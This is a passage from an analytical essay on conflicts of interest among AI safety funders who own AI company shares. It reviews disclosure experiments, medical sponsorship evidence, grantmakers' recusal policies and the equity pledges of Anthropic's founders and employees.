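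Cain has his own early results to defend, but the objection is good, and it applies especially to grantmaking. Unlike the number of coins in a jar, the good a rejected grant would have done can never be measured, so a biased funder can always find a respectable reason for turning it down.

### Advice that is awkward to refuse

People may also follow advice they distrust because refusing it is uncomfortable. In *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013), Sah, Loewenstein and Cain recruited 240 members of the public in Pittsburgh and paired each adviser with a stranger, who had to choose between two die rolls, A and B, for small prizes. Without advice, 98% of people preferred A's prizes. But some advisers would get a roll of their own only if the stranger chose B.

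When these advisers did not disclose their interest, 42% of the strangers chose B, compared with 76% when they did. After disclosure, the strangers reported less trust in the advice and less pleasure in their choice, but also more pressure to help the adviser and more discomfort about saying no. With more valuable prizes, disclosure raised the share choosing B from 30% to 75%.

The pressure depended on who made the disclosure. In a third experiment, 75% of people chose B when they heard about the conflict from the adviser, compared with 53% when they read about it in a private note from the experimenters. Trust was about the same in both groups. Sah and colleagues also found that people gave in less often if they could decide in private or change their minds later.

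A grant applicant depends on the funder far more than these people depended on a stranger outside a research truck. If a programme officer at the invented foundation mentions over lunch that the founders own $2bn of X, the policy institute may take it as a hint to drop the safety law, even though the officer only meant to be honest. A page on the foundation's website should put less pressure on applicants, because they can read it alone before they propose anything, but they are also more likely to miss it. Karnofsky raises his wife's position at the start of meetings, which is somewhat awkward but makes sure that the other person knows.

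### Having nothing to declare

Disclosure appears to work much better when people can still avoid the conflict. In Sah and Loewenstein's *Nothing to Declare* (2014), advisers knew how many dots in a grid of 900 were filled and advised people who could see only nine of the dots. In the first experiment, the advisers could not avoid a conflict, and disclosure backfired as it had with the coins. The average suggestion was 92 dots too high when the conflict was disclosed, compared with 29 when it was hidden.

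In the second experiment, advisers could choose to earn $5 if the other person guessed accurately, or $10 if the guess was at least 100 dots too high. When nobody would learn their choice, 63% took the conflicted payment, compared with 33% when they had to disclose it. In a third experiment with 248 university alumni as advisers, the figures were 39% and 16%. Some of the alumni could choose whether to disclose, and 24% of them accepted the conflict. In this group, everyone who avoided the conflict disclosed their choice, as did just over half of those who accepted it.

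The people receiving advice also did better. About half came within ten dots of the right answer under either form of disclosure, compared with 30% without it. The advice improved because fewer advisers had a conflict, not because conflicted advisers became more honest. In the third experiment, those who took the conflicted payment overstated the number by about 146 dots when they had to disclose it and 144 when they didn't.

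A foundation deciding whether to buy shares in X is in a similar position to those advisers. If it knows it will have to publish the purchase, it may decide the investment isn't worth the trouble. The invented couple already own their $2bn, so they can no longer avoid the conflict by declining an offer. They would have to give up much more than the extra $5 in the experiment.

### Declared funding in medical research

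Disclosure is routine in medicine, but industry-sponsored studies still tend to report more favourable results than other studies. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017) combined 75 papers that compared the two groups in research on drugs and medical devices. The sponsored studies were 27% more likely to find that the product worked and 34% more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. Cochrane rated the evidence for the first finding as moderate quality and for the second as low quality.

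Careless methods do not seem to explain the gap, because the sponsored studies did at least as well as the others on the standard checks and better on blinding (keeping people from knowing who received which treatment). But their conclusions agreed with their own results less often. Companies may also test products they already expect to work, which would explain part of the gap without anyone distorting a result.

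A more recent analysis, *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, looked at 409 influential trials with industry funding. The results favoured the sponsor in 92% of the trials that industry alone funded and in 80% of those with mixed funding.

Most trial reports declare who paid for them, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. These declarations haven't removed the sponsorship effect, although it might have been larger without them. They did let researchers discover the effect, by sorting more than 8,000 trials by funder and comparing how often studies in the two groups succeeded. The difference was 27%, which a doctor couldn't detect by reading one paper.

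The comparison between drug trials and AI safety is loose. A drug company that pays for a trial of its own drug most resembles an AI company that pays for a test of its own model. A foundation that owns shares in an AI company and funds a policy institute has a more distant interest in what the institute concludes.

Researchers who depend on declarations also need a way to check them. Lexchin (2026), in *Doctors' Conflict-of-Interest; What it Looks Like and What to do About it*, cites a study in which 101 of 270 American doctors who wrote treatment guidelines declared no financial conflict although companies had paid them. He also reports that speakers at medical conferences show the slide listing their conflicts for a median of two seconds.

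### When doctors' payments became public

Since 2013, drug and device companies have had to report payments to American doctors, including some as small as $10, for a public database called Open Payments. Lexchin finds mixed evidence on whether this has reduced payments and no evidence that it has changed what doctors prescribe.

An earlier Massachusetts law, from 2009, appears to have had more effect. *Regulating Conflicts of Interest in Medicine Through Public Disclosure* compared prescriptions by 5,730 doctors in Massachusetts and four other states over 48 months. After the law, Massachusetts doctors prescribed fewer brand-name drugs than the others did. The change began before the state released any data, so patients and administrators could not have caused it by reacting to the data. Some doctors may have changed their habits to avoid looking biased, much as the advisers did in the experiments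 on avoidable conflicts.

Guo, Sriram and Manchanda (2020), in *Let the Sunshine In*, compared doctors in counties on either side of the Massachusetts border and also found that prescriptions fell for cholesterol drugs, antidepressants and antipsychotics. An earlier version of their work found that generic prescriptions fell along with branded ones, according to *Keeping a Clean Reputation*. That makes it harder to say that patients benefited, because if doctors had only become less influenced by drug companies, they should have switched to generics instead of prescribing less of both.

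Large payments to doctors have been less likely than small ones to fall after disclosure. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* describes a study of states that published payments, in which doctors who had been taking less than $100 received less afterwards and those who had been taking more than $100 received more. Guo, Sriram and Manchanda (2017), in *The Effect of Information Disclosure on Industry Payments to Physicians*, found that popular doctors and heavy prescribers kept their high consulting and speaking fees. Lexchin reports that nationally, between 2014 and 2018, payments shrank for doctors who received less than $50,000 a year and held steady or grew for those who received more. Surgeons are a partial exception. In *Impact of US industry payment disclosure laws on payments to surgeons*, disclosure was associated with more payments, mostly food and drink, and a lower median value.

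The payment data mostly contradict Sah and Loewenstein's suggestion that disclosure deters large conflicts more than small ones, since a paid holiday looks worse than a free pen. Doctors gave up small benefits that weren't worth the embarrassment and kept the large ones. A donor with $2bn of shares has more to lose by giving up the conflict than any of these doctors did, so publicity alone is unlikely to persuade the donor to sell.

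Few patients used the information. Kanter, Carpenter and colleagues (2019), in *US Nationwide Disclosure of Industry Payments and Public Trust in Physicians*, cite surveys in which fewer than 5% of American adults knew about their own doctor's industry payments or had used the website that lists them. They followed 1,388 people who kept the same doctor between 2014 and 2016. Trust in that doctor fell by 0.56 points on a scale from 5 to 25, relative to trust in three states that already published payments. The comparison group in those three states had only 144 people.

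The drop in trust did not depend on whether people knew that their own doctor had taken money. Kanter and colleagues suspect that critical news coverage had alarmed patients in general. Similarly, if newspapers report that several large donors to AI safety own shares in AI companies, readers may become more suspicious of every group in the field, including those that never took money from these donors.

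### From advisers and doctors to grantmakers

None of these studies looked at people deciding which grants to make. In the experiments, the adviser made a suggestion and someone else decided, so that person could at least try to correct for the conflict. A foundation makes the decision itself. If it discloses its $6bn of shares in X and then rejects the policy institute's $10m application, the institute has no advice to discount, and the foundation's financial reason to reject the application is as strong as it was before the disclosure.

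Readers can correct for a conflict only in what the foundation and its grantees publish, and doing so is harder than it was in the coin experiment. There, every estimator who read the disclosure knew that the adviser wanted a high guess. A legislator who learns that the policy institute's funder owns shares in X must first work out whether the proposed law would help or hurt X, which is often disputed. But a legislator or journalist can get a second opinion from an expert with no stake in X more easily than a patient can change doctors during an illness.

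Strategic exaggeration depends on having an audience, so it could affect a foundation's public arguments but not a quiet rejection. Something like licensing could do more harm inside the foundation. Trustees who have published their holdings may feel they have dealt with the conflict and see no need to recuse anyone or sell any shares. Cain and Banker think the most consequential danger of disclosure may be that people rely on it and stop trying to reduce the conflict itself. The experiments do not test this directly, but it seems plausible because disclosure is much easier than selling $6bn of shares.

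The evidence still gives a funder two good reasons to disclose. A rule requiring it to publish future purchases may deter some of them, if the rule is in place before the investment committee meets. Publishing existing stakes also lets outsiders look for patterns across many grants, as researchers did with drug trials. They could compare how funders with and without AI shares treat similar proposals, though they would have far fewer cases than the 8,000 trials in medicine. Open Philanthropy made such comparisons harder for its early grants when it removed most of its old relationship disclosures in 2017.

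Rejected proposals would still be missing. Suppose the invented foundation receives 20 proposals for laws that would help X and approves 10. It also receives 20 for laws that would hurt X and approves five. Outsiders see 15 grants, a third of them for laws that would cost the foundation money, and may well think it is independent. They cannot see that it approved half of the proposals that would help X and only a quarter of those that would hurt X. If it had received only 10 proposals that would hurt X and approved five, the approval rates would have been equal, but outsiders would have seen the same 15 grants.

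The foundation could publish the number of applications of each kind without naming any applicant. A gap in approval rates would give outsiders a reason to ask why, though it would not prove bias, since the rejected proposals might have been worse. The count would leave out groups that never applied because they guessed what the founders wanted.

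## Recusing people from related grants

Recusal means that a person with a conflict of interest withdraws from a decision. Outsiders cannot correct for bias when a foundation quietly turns down an application, so recusal is meant to keep the bias out of the decision. It works best when only one person has the conflict and somebody equally competent can step in, but funders that own AI shares often meet neither condition.

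### Coefficient Giving's procedure

According to Coefficient Giving's published summary of its internal conflict policy, each grant investigator (a staff member who examines proposals and recommends grants) keeps a list of relationships and financial interests that could overlap with their work. The list covers relatives, partners, close friends, past employers, mentors, people they mentor and anyone who supports them financially. Investigators must update it at least once a year.

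The legal team reviews the lists, consults the organisation's leaders and recommends what to do about each conflict. The measures range from telling the other people who approve the grant, to having an independent reviewer evaluate the proposal, to having the investigator leave the investigation. At the start of every investigation or renewal, the investigator must make sure that their manager and the other approvers know about the conflict and the measures.

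The choice of measure depends on how strong the conflict is, how biased or unfair the process could be or appear, and whether there is a reasonable alternative reviewer. So the same friendship could lead to recusal in a large programme but only to an internal notice in a small one. Coefficient's technical safety team had three grant investigators in late November 2025, which left few possible substitutes.

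The procedure also relies on people reporting their own conflicts. Coefficient promises never to hold excessive disclosure against anyone and may treat a failure to disclose as a performance issue, but the legal team can't review a friendship that nobody discloses. Under the 2025 version of the policy, Open Philanthropy's lawyers drew up a "material conflicts" list that required investigators to take certain steps. The lawyers now "recommend" measures, but the current summary still refers to required steps, so the practice may be the same.

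All staff, including those who don't handle grants, may not trade in companies on a restricted list or trade on important information that isn't public. That is sensible for people who might hear about a dangerous flaw in a model before investors do. But the ban doesn't stop staff from owning shares in the restricted companies. Read literally, it would even stop an employee from selling shares she had bought before the company went on the list.

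The summary covers "team members" and does not mention what donors own. Coefficient Giving's *Our Structure* lists Cari Tuna as chair, and Dustin Moskovitz as a member, of the boards of the two entities where most of Coefficient's staff work. The couple also paid the organisation's operating costs in 2025, according to Open Philanthropy's *Governance*. Their share of its grantmaking may be shrinking, since Tuna told Stanford PACS, a research centre on philanthropy, that Coefficient directed more than $200m from other donors that year. The summary does not specify whether board members count as team members, so outsiders cannot tell whether Tuna or Moskovitz would have to leave a discussion of a grant that could affect Anthropic.

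### Karnofsky's changes of role

Holden Karnofsky gave up his power over grants in stages, and only one of the moves was openly a response to his conflict of interest. In February 2023, he announced in *Taking a leave of absence from Open Philanthropy* (Karnofsky, 2023) that he would step back from 8 March to work directly on AI safety. He was worried that transformative AI might arrive within a decade and preferred helping to build several organisations to running one indefinitely. He did not mention his marriage to Anthropic's president as a reason. Alexander Berger, until then his co-chief executive, ran Open Philanthropy alone during the leave.

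Karnofsky then returned with a new title, Director of AI Strategy. Berger (2024), in *Holden Karnofsky is Leaving Open Phil for the Carnegie Endowment*, announced Karnofsky's departure on 29 April 2024 and wrote that he had stopped helping to run the organisation in July 2023.

According to Karnofsky's *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace*, he had already withdrawn from most grantmaking before he left the organisation, but outsiders' confusion about this was a significant problem because he had overseen grants in the past. He thought leaving would help the organisation by making it clearer that he did not decide its grants, which mattered more because of his marriage.

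He told forum readers that he had no authority over grants while at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank on international affairs. Carnegie disclosed his marriage and his wife's stakes in AI companies on his profile. He stayed on Open Philanthropy's board "at least for the time being", which still linked him to its grants, because a board oversees the chief executive who runs the grantmaking.

Karnofsky joined Anthropic in January 2025. Open Philanthropy's governance page from that year lists four members for each of its two boards, and he is not among them. Coefficient's 2026 page omits him too. Both pages list only current members, so they don't show whether he left the board before joining Anthropic.

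One forum reader had objected to the Carnegie move, arguing that the conflict was more alarming in someone trying to influence national policy. Karnofsky replied that the conflict wasn't going away and that people would have to decide for themselves how to weigh it. His departure protected Open Philanthropy's grants from the conflict, but not his policy advice. According to the Berkman Klein Center's *Holden Karnofsky*, he now helps design Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards that more capable models require. His interest is at least easier to see in that role, since people know he works for Anthropic.

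### When the conflicted person knows the most

The Long-Term Future Fund pools money from many donors and makes grants to individuals and organisations. In February 2020 one of its managers published a draft conflict policy, *Request for Feedback*. Under the draft, a manager would have sufficient reason to step aside if they were the applicant's partner, recent former partner or close relative. A manager who shared a house with the applicant could still vote, as long as the fund disclosed this publicly when it recommended the grant.

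Several readers found this too lax, and one also wanted recusal for close friendships and active collaborations. The drafter replied that usually only one or two managers knew enough to assess a proposal, and those were also the people most likely to know the applicant. The managers worked part-time and together couldn't spend more than about an hour on each grant. If the expert withdrew, the others would either reject good proposals or vote mostly on how much they trusted the expert's opinion. The drafter preferred to seek more outside references and perhaps give the conflicted manager's vote less weight.

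Another commenter saw little downside to recusal, because the recused manager could still give information while the others voted. A critic replied that a Supreme Court justice who steps aside stays out of the debate as well as the vote, and that a policy achieves nothing if the conflicted person still makes the decision in practice.

The drafter's argument is strongest for small grants to little-known individuals, and much weaker for the invented foundation, which is considering a $10m grant. The foundation could pay an outside expert $50,000 to assess the policy institute's proposal, adding only 0.5% to the cost. An expert with no ties to X might take longer to find, but the foundation has the money to search for one.

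The fund's later interim rules were closer to what the critics wanted. By default, a manager with a conflict neither discusses the grant nor votes on it, and gives up access to the evaluation document so that colleagues can write freely. The manager may still offer information, as an outside referee would. If nobody else can assess the proposal, the fund tries to pass it to another good grantmaker. It evaluates the proposal despite the conflict only after senior people have discussed the case. The rules do not require the fund to publish recusals.

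The Survival and Flourishing Fund makes recusal less disruptive by using more evaluators. In one earlier round, which distributed $9.6m, evaluators declared their conflicts and voted on how to treat them. An evaluator with a conflict could answer questions about the applicant but could not otherwise join the discussion or direct money to the applicant. The other evaluators could often provide the missing funding, because the fund gives money to applicants that at least one evaluator strongly favours, even if most do not.

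The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* may contain an example of recusal. Two of the main group's six evaluators, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, run the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The main group recommended $46,000 for the institute, while a separate group of three evaluators recommended $1.56m. Recusal by Bourgon and Soares could explain part of that gap, but the announcement doesn't list who stepped aside, and the two groups may just have disagreed.

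Jaan Tallinn, whose money the evaluators were distributing, had much more freedom than they did. He could decide how far to defer to each of them and adjust the final amounts. The fund's rules also let him talk to the evaluators as much as he liked and make grants they hadn't endorsed. The recusals apply to evaluators with ties to applicants and leave Tallinn, who owns shares in AI companies, in charge of the grants.

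That arrangement hasn't prevented grants to opponents of the AI companies. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's list for 2026 includes PauseAI Global, which campaigns to halt the development of the most powerful AI systems. Tallinn gave $1.017m and Moskovitz, who had joined as a second funder, gave $480,000. A successful campaign would probably lower the value of Anthropic, in which both men invested early. The grants are evidence against the claim that AI investors won't fund such work, but they can't show whether either donor would have funded a larger proposal, or one more likely to succeed.

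### The rule for US federal officials

American federal officials face a stricter rule, and breaking it is a crime. Section 208 of title 18 of the US Code bars executive branch employees from participating personally and substantially in a particular matter if they know it would directly and predictably affect their financial interests. The rule also covers the financial interests of their spouse, their minor children and any company with which they are negotiating for a job. Officials can get waivers, and small holdings of listed shares are exempt.

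If Karnofsky had worked in government, he would have had to recuse himself from decisions that directly affected Anthropic's value unless he got a waiver. Coefficient's lawyers may choose a milder measure than recusal if no suitable replacement is available.

Officials must also count as their own the interests of any outside organisation they serve as a trustee, director or employee. If the invented foundation adopted this rule for its own grants, everyone who worked there would have an interest in its $6bn of X. They would all have to step aside from the policy institute's application, leaving nobody to decide it. Recusal is practical in government because the organisation with the conflicting interest is usually outside government, so other officials can make the decision.

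The federal rule also has gaps. It does not apply to the president or vice-president. It covers particular matters, including some regulations aimed at a single industry, but not broad choices about which problems the government should work on.

### What remains when the couple step aside

Suppose the investigator handling the policy institute's application used to work at X and still owns $50,000 of its shares. On the same assumptions as before, her expected loss from the grant is $100, and the couple's is $4m. All three withdraw, and another trustee makes the decision with help from an outside reviewer.

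After the recusal, the foundation still has an expected loss of $12m, so the new decision-maker has the same reason to treat a $10m project as costing $22m. They may feel more comfortable doing so because the people with a personal stake are no longer involved. Rules like Coefficient's would cover the investigator's $100 but might not cover the foundation's $12m.

The replacement also knows who the couple are and what they own. If they can remove her from the board or cut next year's budget, she has a reason to consider their reaction even if they never mention the grant. A junior employee who takes over from a recused manager has the same reason to consider the manager's reaction.

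Donors also make decisions that are hard to delegate, above all how much to spend on each cause. In the comments under *Taking a leave of absence from Open Philanthropy*, a reader asked whether Berger's promotion might reduce spending on long-term risks. Moskovitz replied that he, Tuna, Karnofsky and Berger had always made those spending decisions together, and that he expected the spending to rise. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic and Karnofsky was married to its president, but recusing them from individual grants would not have kept them out of those decisions.

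Recusal fails to cover decisions about scope in the same way. If the couple ruled out work on legislation two years ago, they could comply fully with the recusal policy by stepping back from every later grant that involved X, and the exclusion would still stand.

Outsiders can check a recusal only if the funder publishes a record of it. The foundation could list who approved each AI grant and who recused themselves. For rejected applications, it could publish the number of recusals without identifying the applicants. Outsiders would still depend on the foundation to keep honest records, but a former employee or an auditor could contradict a false one. Open Philanthropy decided in 2017 to stop publishing most relationship disclosures, which removed one way to check whether the right people had recused themselves.

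### A firewall between donors and grantmakers

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum suggested a firewall between funders with ties to Anthropic and the people who choose grants. The commenter worried that grantees might go easy on Anthropic, or be especially hard on OpenAI, even if no funder wanted them to. Once policymakers learned about the money, grantees would have to prove that it hadn't influenced their proposals, and rivals such as OpenAI would have a strong incentive to keep bringing it up. The commenter expected a firewall to help only somewhat and didn't describe how to set one up.

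Serious recusal would start by separating the panel's budget from the foundation's shares. Suppose the hypothetical foundation gives an independent panel $300m in cash to spend over three years and cannot take it back. The panel could then treat the policy institute's project as costing $10m instead of $22m, because a fall in X's price would not reduce the panel's funds. The foundation would still lose $1.2bn if the law passed.

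Giving the panel an annual percentage of the foundation's assets would be a poor substitute. At 5%, the panel would receive $500m a year while the foundation had $10bn. If X's share price fell 20%, the foundation's assets would fall to $8.8bn and the panel's funding to $440m. The panel's members would therefore have a reason to worry about the share price even if they never spoke to the couple.

The couple would also have to give up the power to appoint and dismiss panel members and to change the panel's scope during the three years. They could not discuss pending applications with the panel. The Survival and Flourishing Fund does nearly the opposite, letting donors and evaluators communicate freely. Its budget is also flexible. It expected to distribute $14m to $28m in its main round for 2026 and ended up distributing $63.64m. Applicants benefited from that flexibility, but it also shows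 how much donors control until late in the process.

Coefficient has some organisational separation from Good Ventures, which had no employees of its own in 2025 and relied on Open Philanthropy's staff for research and recommendations. But the donors, Tuna and Moskovitz, sit on Coefficient's boards, so they have roles in both organisations.

Even a well-built firewall would not stop the couple from influencing the panel when its money ran out. Panel members who hoped for another $300m would know which grants might upset the couple, and a detailed public disclosure of the couple's shares would make those grants easier to identify. The couple could avoid the problem by making a single gift large enough to last for decades, but many donors would reasonably refuse to do this because they could not then replace a panel that made bad grants.

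Recusal also wouldn't stop influence through friendships. A ban on discussing applications is hard to enforce in a field where people have worked together, lived together and married each other. An outsider can't find out what the couple said to a panel member over dinner. If the foundation publishes the terms of the gift, an outsider can more easily check who appoints the panel, whether the money has already been transferred, and who decides what happens after the third year.

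## Pledging to give away the gains

An equity pledge is a promise to give away shares or the money made from them. Recusal would leave the hypothetical couple with their $2bn of shares in X, so critics could still accuse them of funding AI safety in ways that make them richer. A pledge is the easiest way to answer that accusation, because the donor gives up nothing on the day of the promise. Its effect depends on how hard it would be to back out.

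### How firmly a pledge binds

A donor who drops a publicly announced pledge mainly risks embarrassment. A pledge run by an organisation adds a public list of names and some pressure from other signatories, but nobody can sue a donor for breaking it. Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, two of Anthropic's co-founders, signed the Giving What We Can pledge to donate at least 10% of their income to effective charities. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* notes that this pledge isn't legally binding.

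If a pledge is a contract, someone can sue to enforce it. A gift to a donor-advised fund is even more binding, because a charity already owns the shares and the donor can only advise on where the money goes.

| Kind of pledge | What holds the donor to it | Real case |
|---|---|---|
| Public statement | Reputation | The Anthropic co-founders' 80% |
| Signed, unenforceable pledge | Reputation and a public list | Giving What We Can, the Giving Pledge |
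| Contract | Somebody who can sue | Anthropic's written plan to match employees' gifts |
| Shares in a donor-advised fund | A charity owns them | 4.6 million of Dario Amodei's shares |

### The co-founders' 80%

Anthropic's seven co-founders hold about 1.69 billion shares between them. At the listing price of $83, 80% of those shares were worth $112bn, and each $1 change in the share price changes that value by about $1.35bn.

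Anthropic dates its co-founders' giving pledge to the company's founding. Dario Amodei set it out in an essay in January 2026, and the company later wrote in its S-1 that the co-founders "have each pledged to dedicate 80% of their personal equity" to philanthropic causes. But the S-1 also describes the pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, according to Canelakes (2026) in *'Voluntary, revocable'*. The founders have not settled the timing, amounts or recipients. Sataua (2026) reported in *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* that they could give to working charities, private foundations, donor-advised funds or other philanthropic vehicles.

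That wording also doesn't specify what the 80% is a percentage of. A founder might count the shares held when the company started, on the day of the listing, or at death. Anthropic named all seven founders as selling shareholders in the S-1, and a founder who sold some shares could argue that the cash was no longer equity.

Amodei's 4.6 million shares in donor-advised funds are the firmest part of his pledge. If they count towards it, they cover about 2% of the total.

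### The match for employees

About half of Anthropic's employees take part in a programme in which the company adds its own shares to those they pledge. Under the early terms, employees could pledge up to half of their equity, and Anthropic would add three shares for each one. For newer employees, it adds one share for each one pledged, on up to a quarter of their equity, according to Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Pre-IPO DAF Transfers*.

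Suppose two employees each own 100,000 shares and pledge as much as the company will match. Under the early terms, the first gives 50,000 shares and the company adds 150,000, so charities get 200,000. Under the later terms, the second gives 25,000 and the company adds 25,000, so charities get 50,000.

*Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) lists the matching plan among the material contracts that Anthropic filed with its S-1. Employees should therefore have a stronger claim on the company's matching shares than anyone has on the 80% the founders pledged.

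The other shareholders pay for the match, because each new share makes theirs a smaller part of the company. Weinberg reported on the expense in *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders*, after Anthropic showed its accounts to prospective investors. Token Runner's *Five Percent, If* (2026) puts it at $541m for 2025, about 4% of operating expenses. Much more expense may follow. Canelakes cites a TechCrunch estimate that employees have pledged about $23bn of stock, which would draw $53bn in matching shares at a share price of $95. For those figures to fit, about two-thirds of the pledged shares must be on the three-for-one terms.

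The match complicates conflicts of interest. Before pledging, the first employee would lose $1m if Anthropic's share price fell by $10. Afterwards, she would lose $500,000 and the charities she chose would lose $2m. If she later became a grantmaker, she would have half her original personal interest in Anthropic, plus a charitable interest four times as large as the personal interest she kept.

### The Public Benefit Fund

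Anthropic announced on 18 October that it would commit 5% of its shares to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund (*Investing in the public benefit*, 2026). The stake is 846.8 million shares, worth about $70bn at the listing price. Anthropic said that roughly 20% of its shares would now go to the public good, but that figure includes the existing founders' pledges and employee programme.

The announcement made the 5% subject to stockholder approval. Eight days later, the company reported in its S-1 that it had contributed the shares but did not mention a vote, as Token Runner noticed.

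The fund is a limited liability company that Anthropic wholly owns. Until Anthropic's board approves a way of governing the fund, the board decides what it gives away, and the fund may donate or sell its shares. For accounting purposes, the shares do not count as outstanding while the fund holds them. Anthropic has in effect set aside part of its own property for good causes, so the commitment is closer to a public statement than to a gift, even though the shares have formally moved.

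The board may also add as much as 2% of the company each time the share price rises 50% above the previous milestone, starting from the listing price. The first milestone is $124.50. The price must close above it on at least 90 of the last 120 trading days and average above it over the final ten days.

This rule makes the fund unusually sensitive to Anthropic's share price. If the price rose 50%, to $124.50, the original shares would be worth about $105bn and the new ones about $42bn, so the fund could more than double, from $70bn to $147bn. Anyone hoping for a grant from the fund therefore has a strong reason to want the price to rise.

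AI safety groups may see little of this money. Anthropic said it does its safety research inside the company because that work also has commercial value, and it named help for workers hurt by AI as one thing the fund could support. It also promised not to use the fund's shares for lobbying or political giving. Token Runner found that promise in the announcement but not in the S-1.

### The couple's pledge

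Suppose that the invented couple promise 80% of their $2bn of X to charity. They would keep $400m and give $1.6bn. On the same assumptions about the grant and the law as before:

- Expected loss to the couple: 0.01 × 0.20 × $0.4bn = $0.8m
- Expected loss to the charities: 0.01 × 0.20 × $1.6bn = $3.2m

The total is still $4m. If the couple give the shares to their own foundation, the pledge would reduce their conflict of interest but increase the foundation's. The foundation's expected loss would rise from $12m to $15.2m, and a trustee who counts lost future grants would treat the policy institute's $10m project as costing $25.2m instead of $22m.

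The couple's loss falls to $0.8m only if they are certain to keep the promise. A sceptic who thinks they have a 50% chance of keeping it should add back half of the $3.2m, for an expected loss of $2.4m.

It also matters whether they pledge shares or dollars. Suppose they pledge $1.6bn in cash, to come from selling X. If the law passes, their $2bn of shares falls to $1.6bn. They owe all of that to charity, so they lose the $400m they would have kept. Their expected loss is then 1% of $400m, or $4m, the same as before the pledge. A cash pledge might suit a charity that wants a predictable budget, but it doesn't reduce the conflict. The Anthropic founders pledged a share of their equity, which avoids this problem.

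Even 20% of a very large stake is a lot of money. Daniela Amodei's expected loss from a similar grant aimed at Anthropic would drop from $40m to $8m, which is still twice the $4m the invented couple stood to lose before their pledge.

### Control, status and a bigger gift

Until the couple hand over their $2bn of shares, they can vote them, borrow against them or change their minds about the gift. Anthropic's founders can keep their voting control even after they give. Their 50.1% of the votes comes from a single special share, which has no economic rights and therefore no financial value to give away. Sataua explains that a founder can help decide how to vote that share as long as he or she keeps at least 2% of the ordinary voting shares he or she held at the listing. The founders could therefore give away 98% of their stakes, far more than they pledged, and still control those votes.

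An outside trust can elect a majority of Anthropic's directors, which limits that power. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that the founders will largely run the company indefinitely and can overrule the trust with the employees' help.

Amodei also keeps his votes on the shares he gave to his donor-advised funds, through two irrevocable proxies that Rijo found among the exhibits. The charity owns the shares and will get the money, but the gift did not reduce his say in the company.

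Status is harder to measure. Someone who built a company, or spotted it early, will probably want it to be admired even after giving away every share. A large pledge may strengthen that loyalty by giving it a moral purpose. For example, a founder who means to spend the money on vaccines can feel justified in opposing a law that threatens it. In March 2026, when Anthropic's valuation was $380bn, Transformer estimated that the founders' pledges were worth $37.8bn. Eight months later, they were worth about three times as much.

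### Do donors keep these promises?

The closest precedent is the Giving Pledge, which Bill Gates, Melinda French Gates and Warren Buffett launched in 2010. Its signatories, nearly all billionaires, promise at least half of their wealth to charity during their lives or in their wills, but the pledge isn't legally binding. *The Giving Pledge at 15* (2025), a report by the left-leaning American think tank the Institute for Policy Studies, found that 22 American signatories had died and only eight of them had given away half of their fortunes, even counting what they left in their wills. Laura and John Arnold were the only living couple among the original American signatories who had done so.

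The Giving Pledge called the analysis misleading and said that it relied on incomplete data. The count is also somewhat unfair to living signatories, who can still give through their wills, but this doesn't apply to the other 14 who died. The think tank also found that the original signatories who were still billionaires had almost quadrupled their combined wealth since 2010. Donors whose shares grow that fast can give away large sums every year and still fall further behind on their pledges.

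Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told the Associated Press that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". But he expects AI donors to feel more urgency than earlier donors, because they think AI is both very dangerous and very promising.

Transformer, which gets most of its funding from Coefficient Giving, also found guarded optimism. David Callahan, the editor of Inside Philanthropy, said that the very rich often give little at first because they are busy, but he thought Anthropic's people would follow through eventually, since there isn't much else to do with so much money. Leif Wenar, a Stanford philosopher and a severe critic of effective altruism, also expected them mostly to honour their pledges. The philosopher Émile Torres was more worried that their values would change. These are guesses about particular people, and the Giving Pledge figures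 are a better guide to how often such pledges are kept. However, Anthropic's founders have pledged a larger fraction than most Giving Pledge signatories, and earlier in their careers.

A willing donor may also lose the money. After Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022, the Future Fund, a charity he backed, could not pay grants it had promised. Jeff Kaufman, who works at the biosecurity group SecureBio, told Transformer that even a crash in AI shares would be less harmful than FTX's collapse, because nobody would have grounds to demand back donations of legitimately earned equity.

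### What the lock-up delays

A lock-up bars insiders from selling their shares for a period after a listing. Most Anthropic shareholders face a lock-up of up to 180 days from the prospectus of 18 November 2026, so it ends by mid-May 2027 at the latest. The founders' lock-up lasts up to 365 days, but it could end sooner, after the company reports its results for the third quarter of 2027, and they may be able to sell part of their holdings after about 180 days.

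Some employees can sell shares earlier. Directors, officers and staff other than the founders could sell up to 315 million shares on the first day of trading, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026). Four more releases between 15 December and 2 February bring the total to about 1.6 billion, including shares owned by other investors. Another 1.7 billion can be sold soon after the company reports its annual results. But many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares before spring.

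A winter without donations would not show that the founders have broken their pledge. But the lock-up means they will keep their full financial interest in the company through much of 2027, while they argue publicly about how governments should regulate it. They also risk a fall in the share price before they can give. Michael Kramer, the fund manager who wrote the MarketWatch article, thinks the supply of newly released shares could itself push the price down.

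### Buying goodwill or giving up the gain

Critics object that a pledge earns goodwill now for a gift that may never be made. Rao (2026), in *Anthropic pledges at least 5% of shares to public-benefit fund*, noted that Anthropic announced the fund while preparing to list its shares and facing an increasingly negative public reaction to AI. That timing fits the critics' account but can't establish a motive. The founders' pledge fits their account less well if, as Anthropic says, the founders made it when the company was new and had little public reputation to protect.

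The critics have a better argument about who will get the money. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, quoted by Transformer, predicted that donors from the industry would be "hesitant to bite the hand that feeds them" and would favour charities that suit their interests. Transformer expected groups that test models or do technical safety research to do well, and campaigners for a halt, such as PauseAI, to get little. One counterexample is that Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz gave money to PauseAI Global, though neither works at Anthropic.

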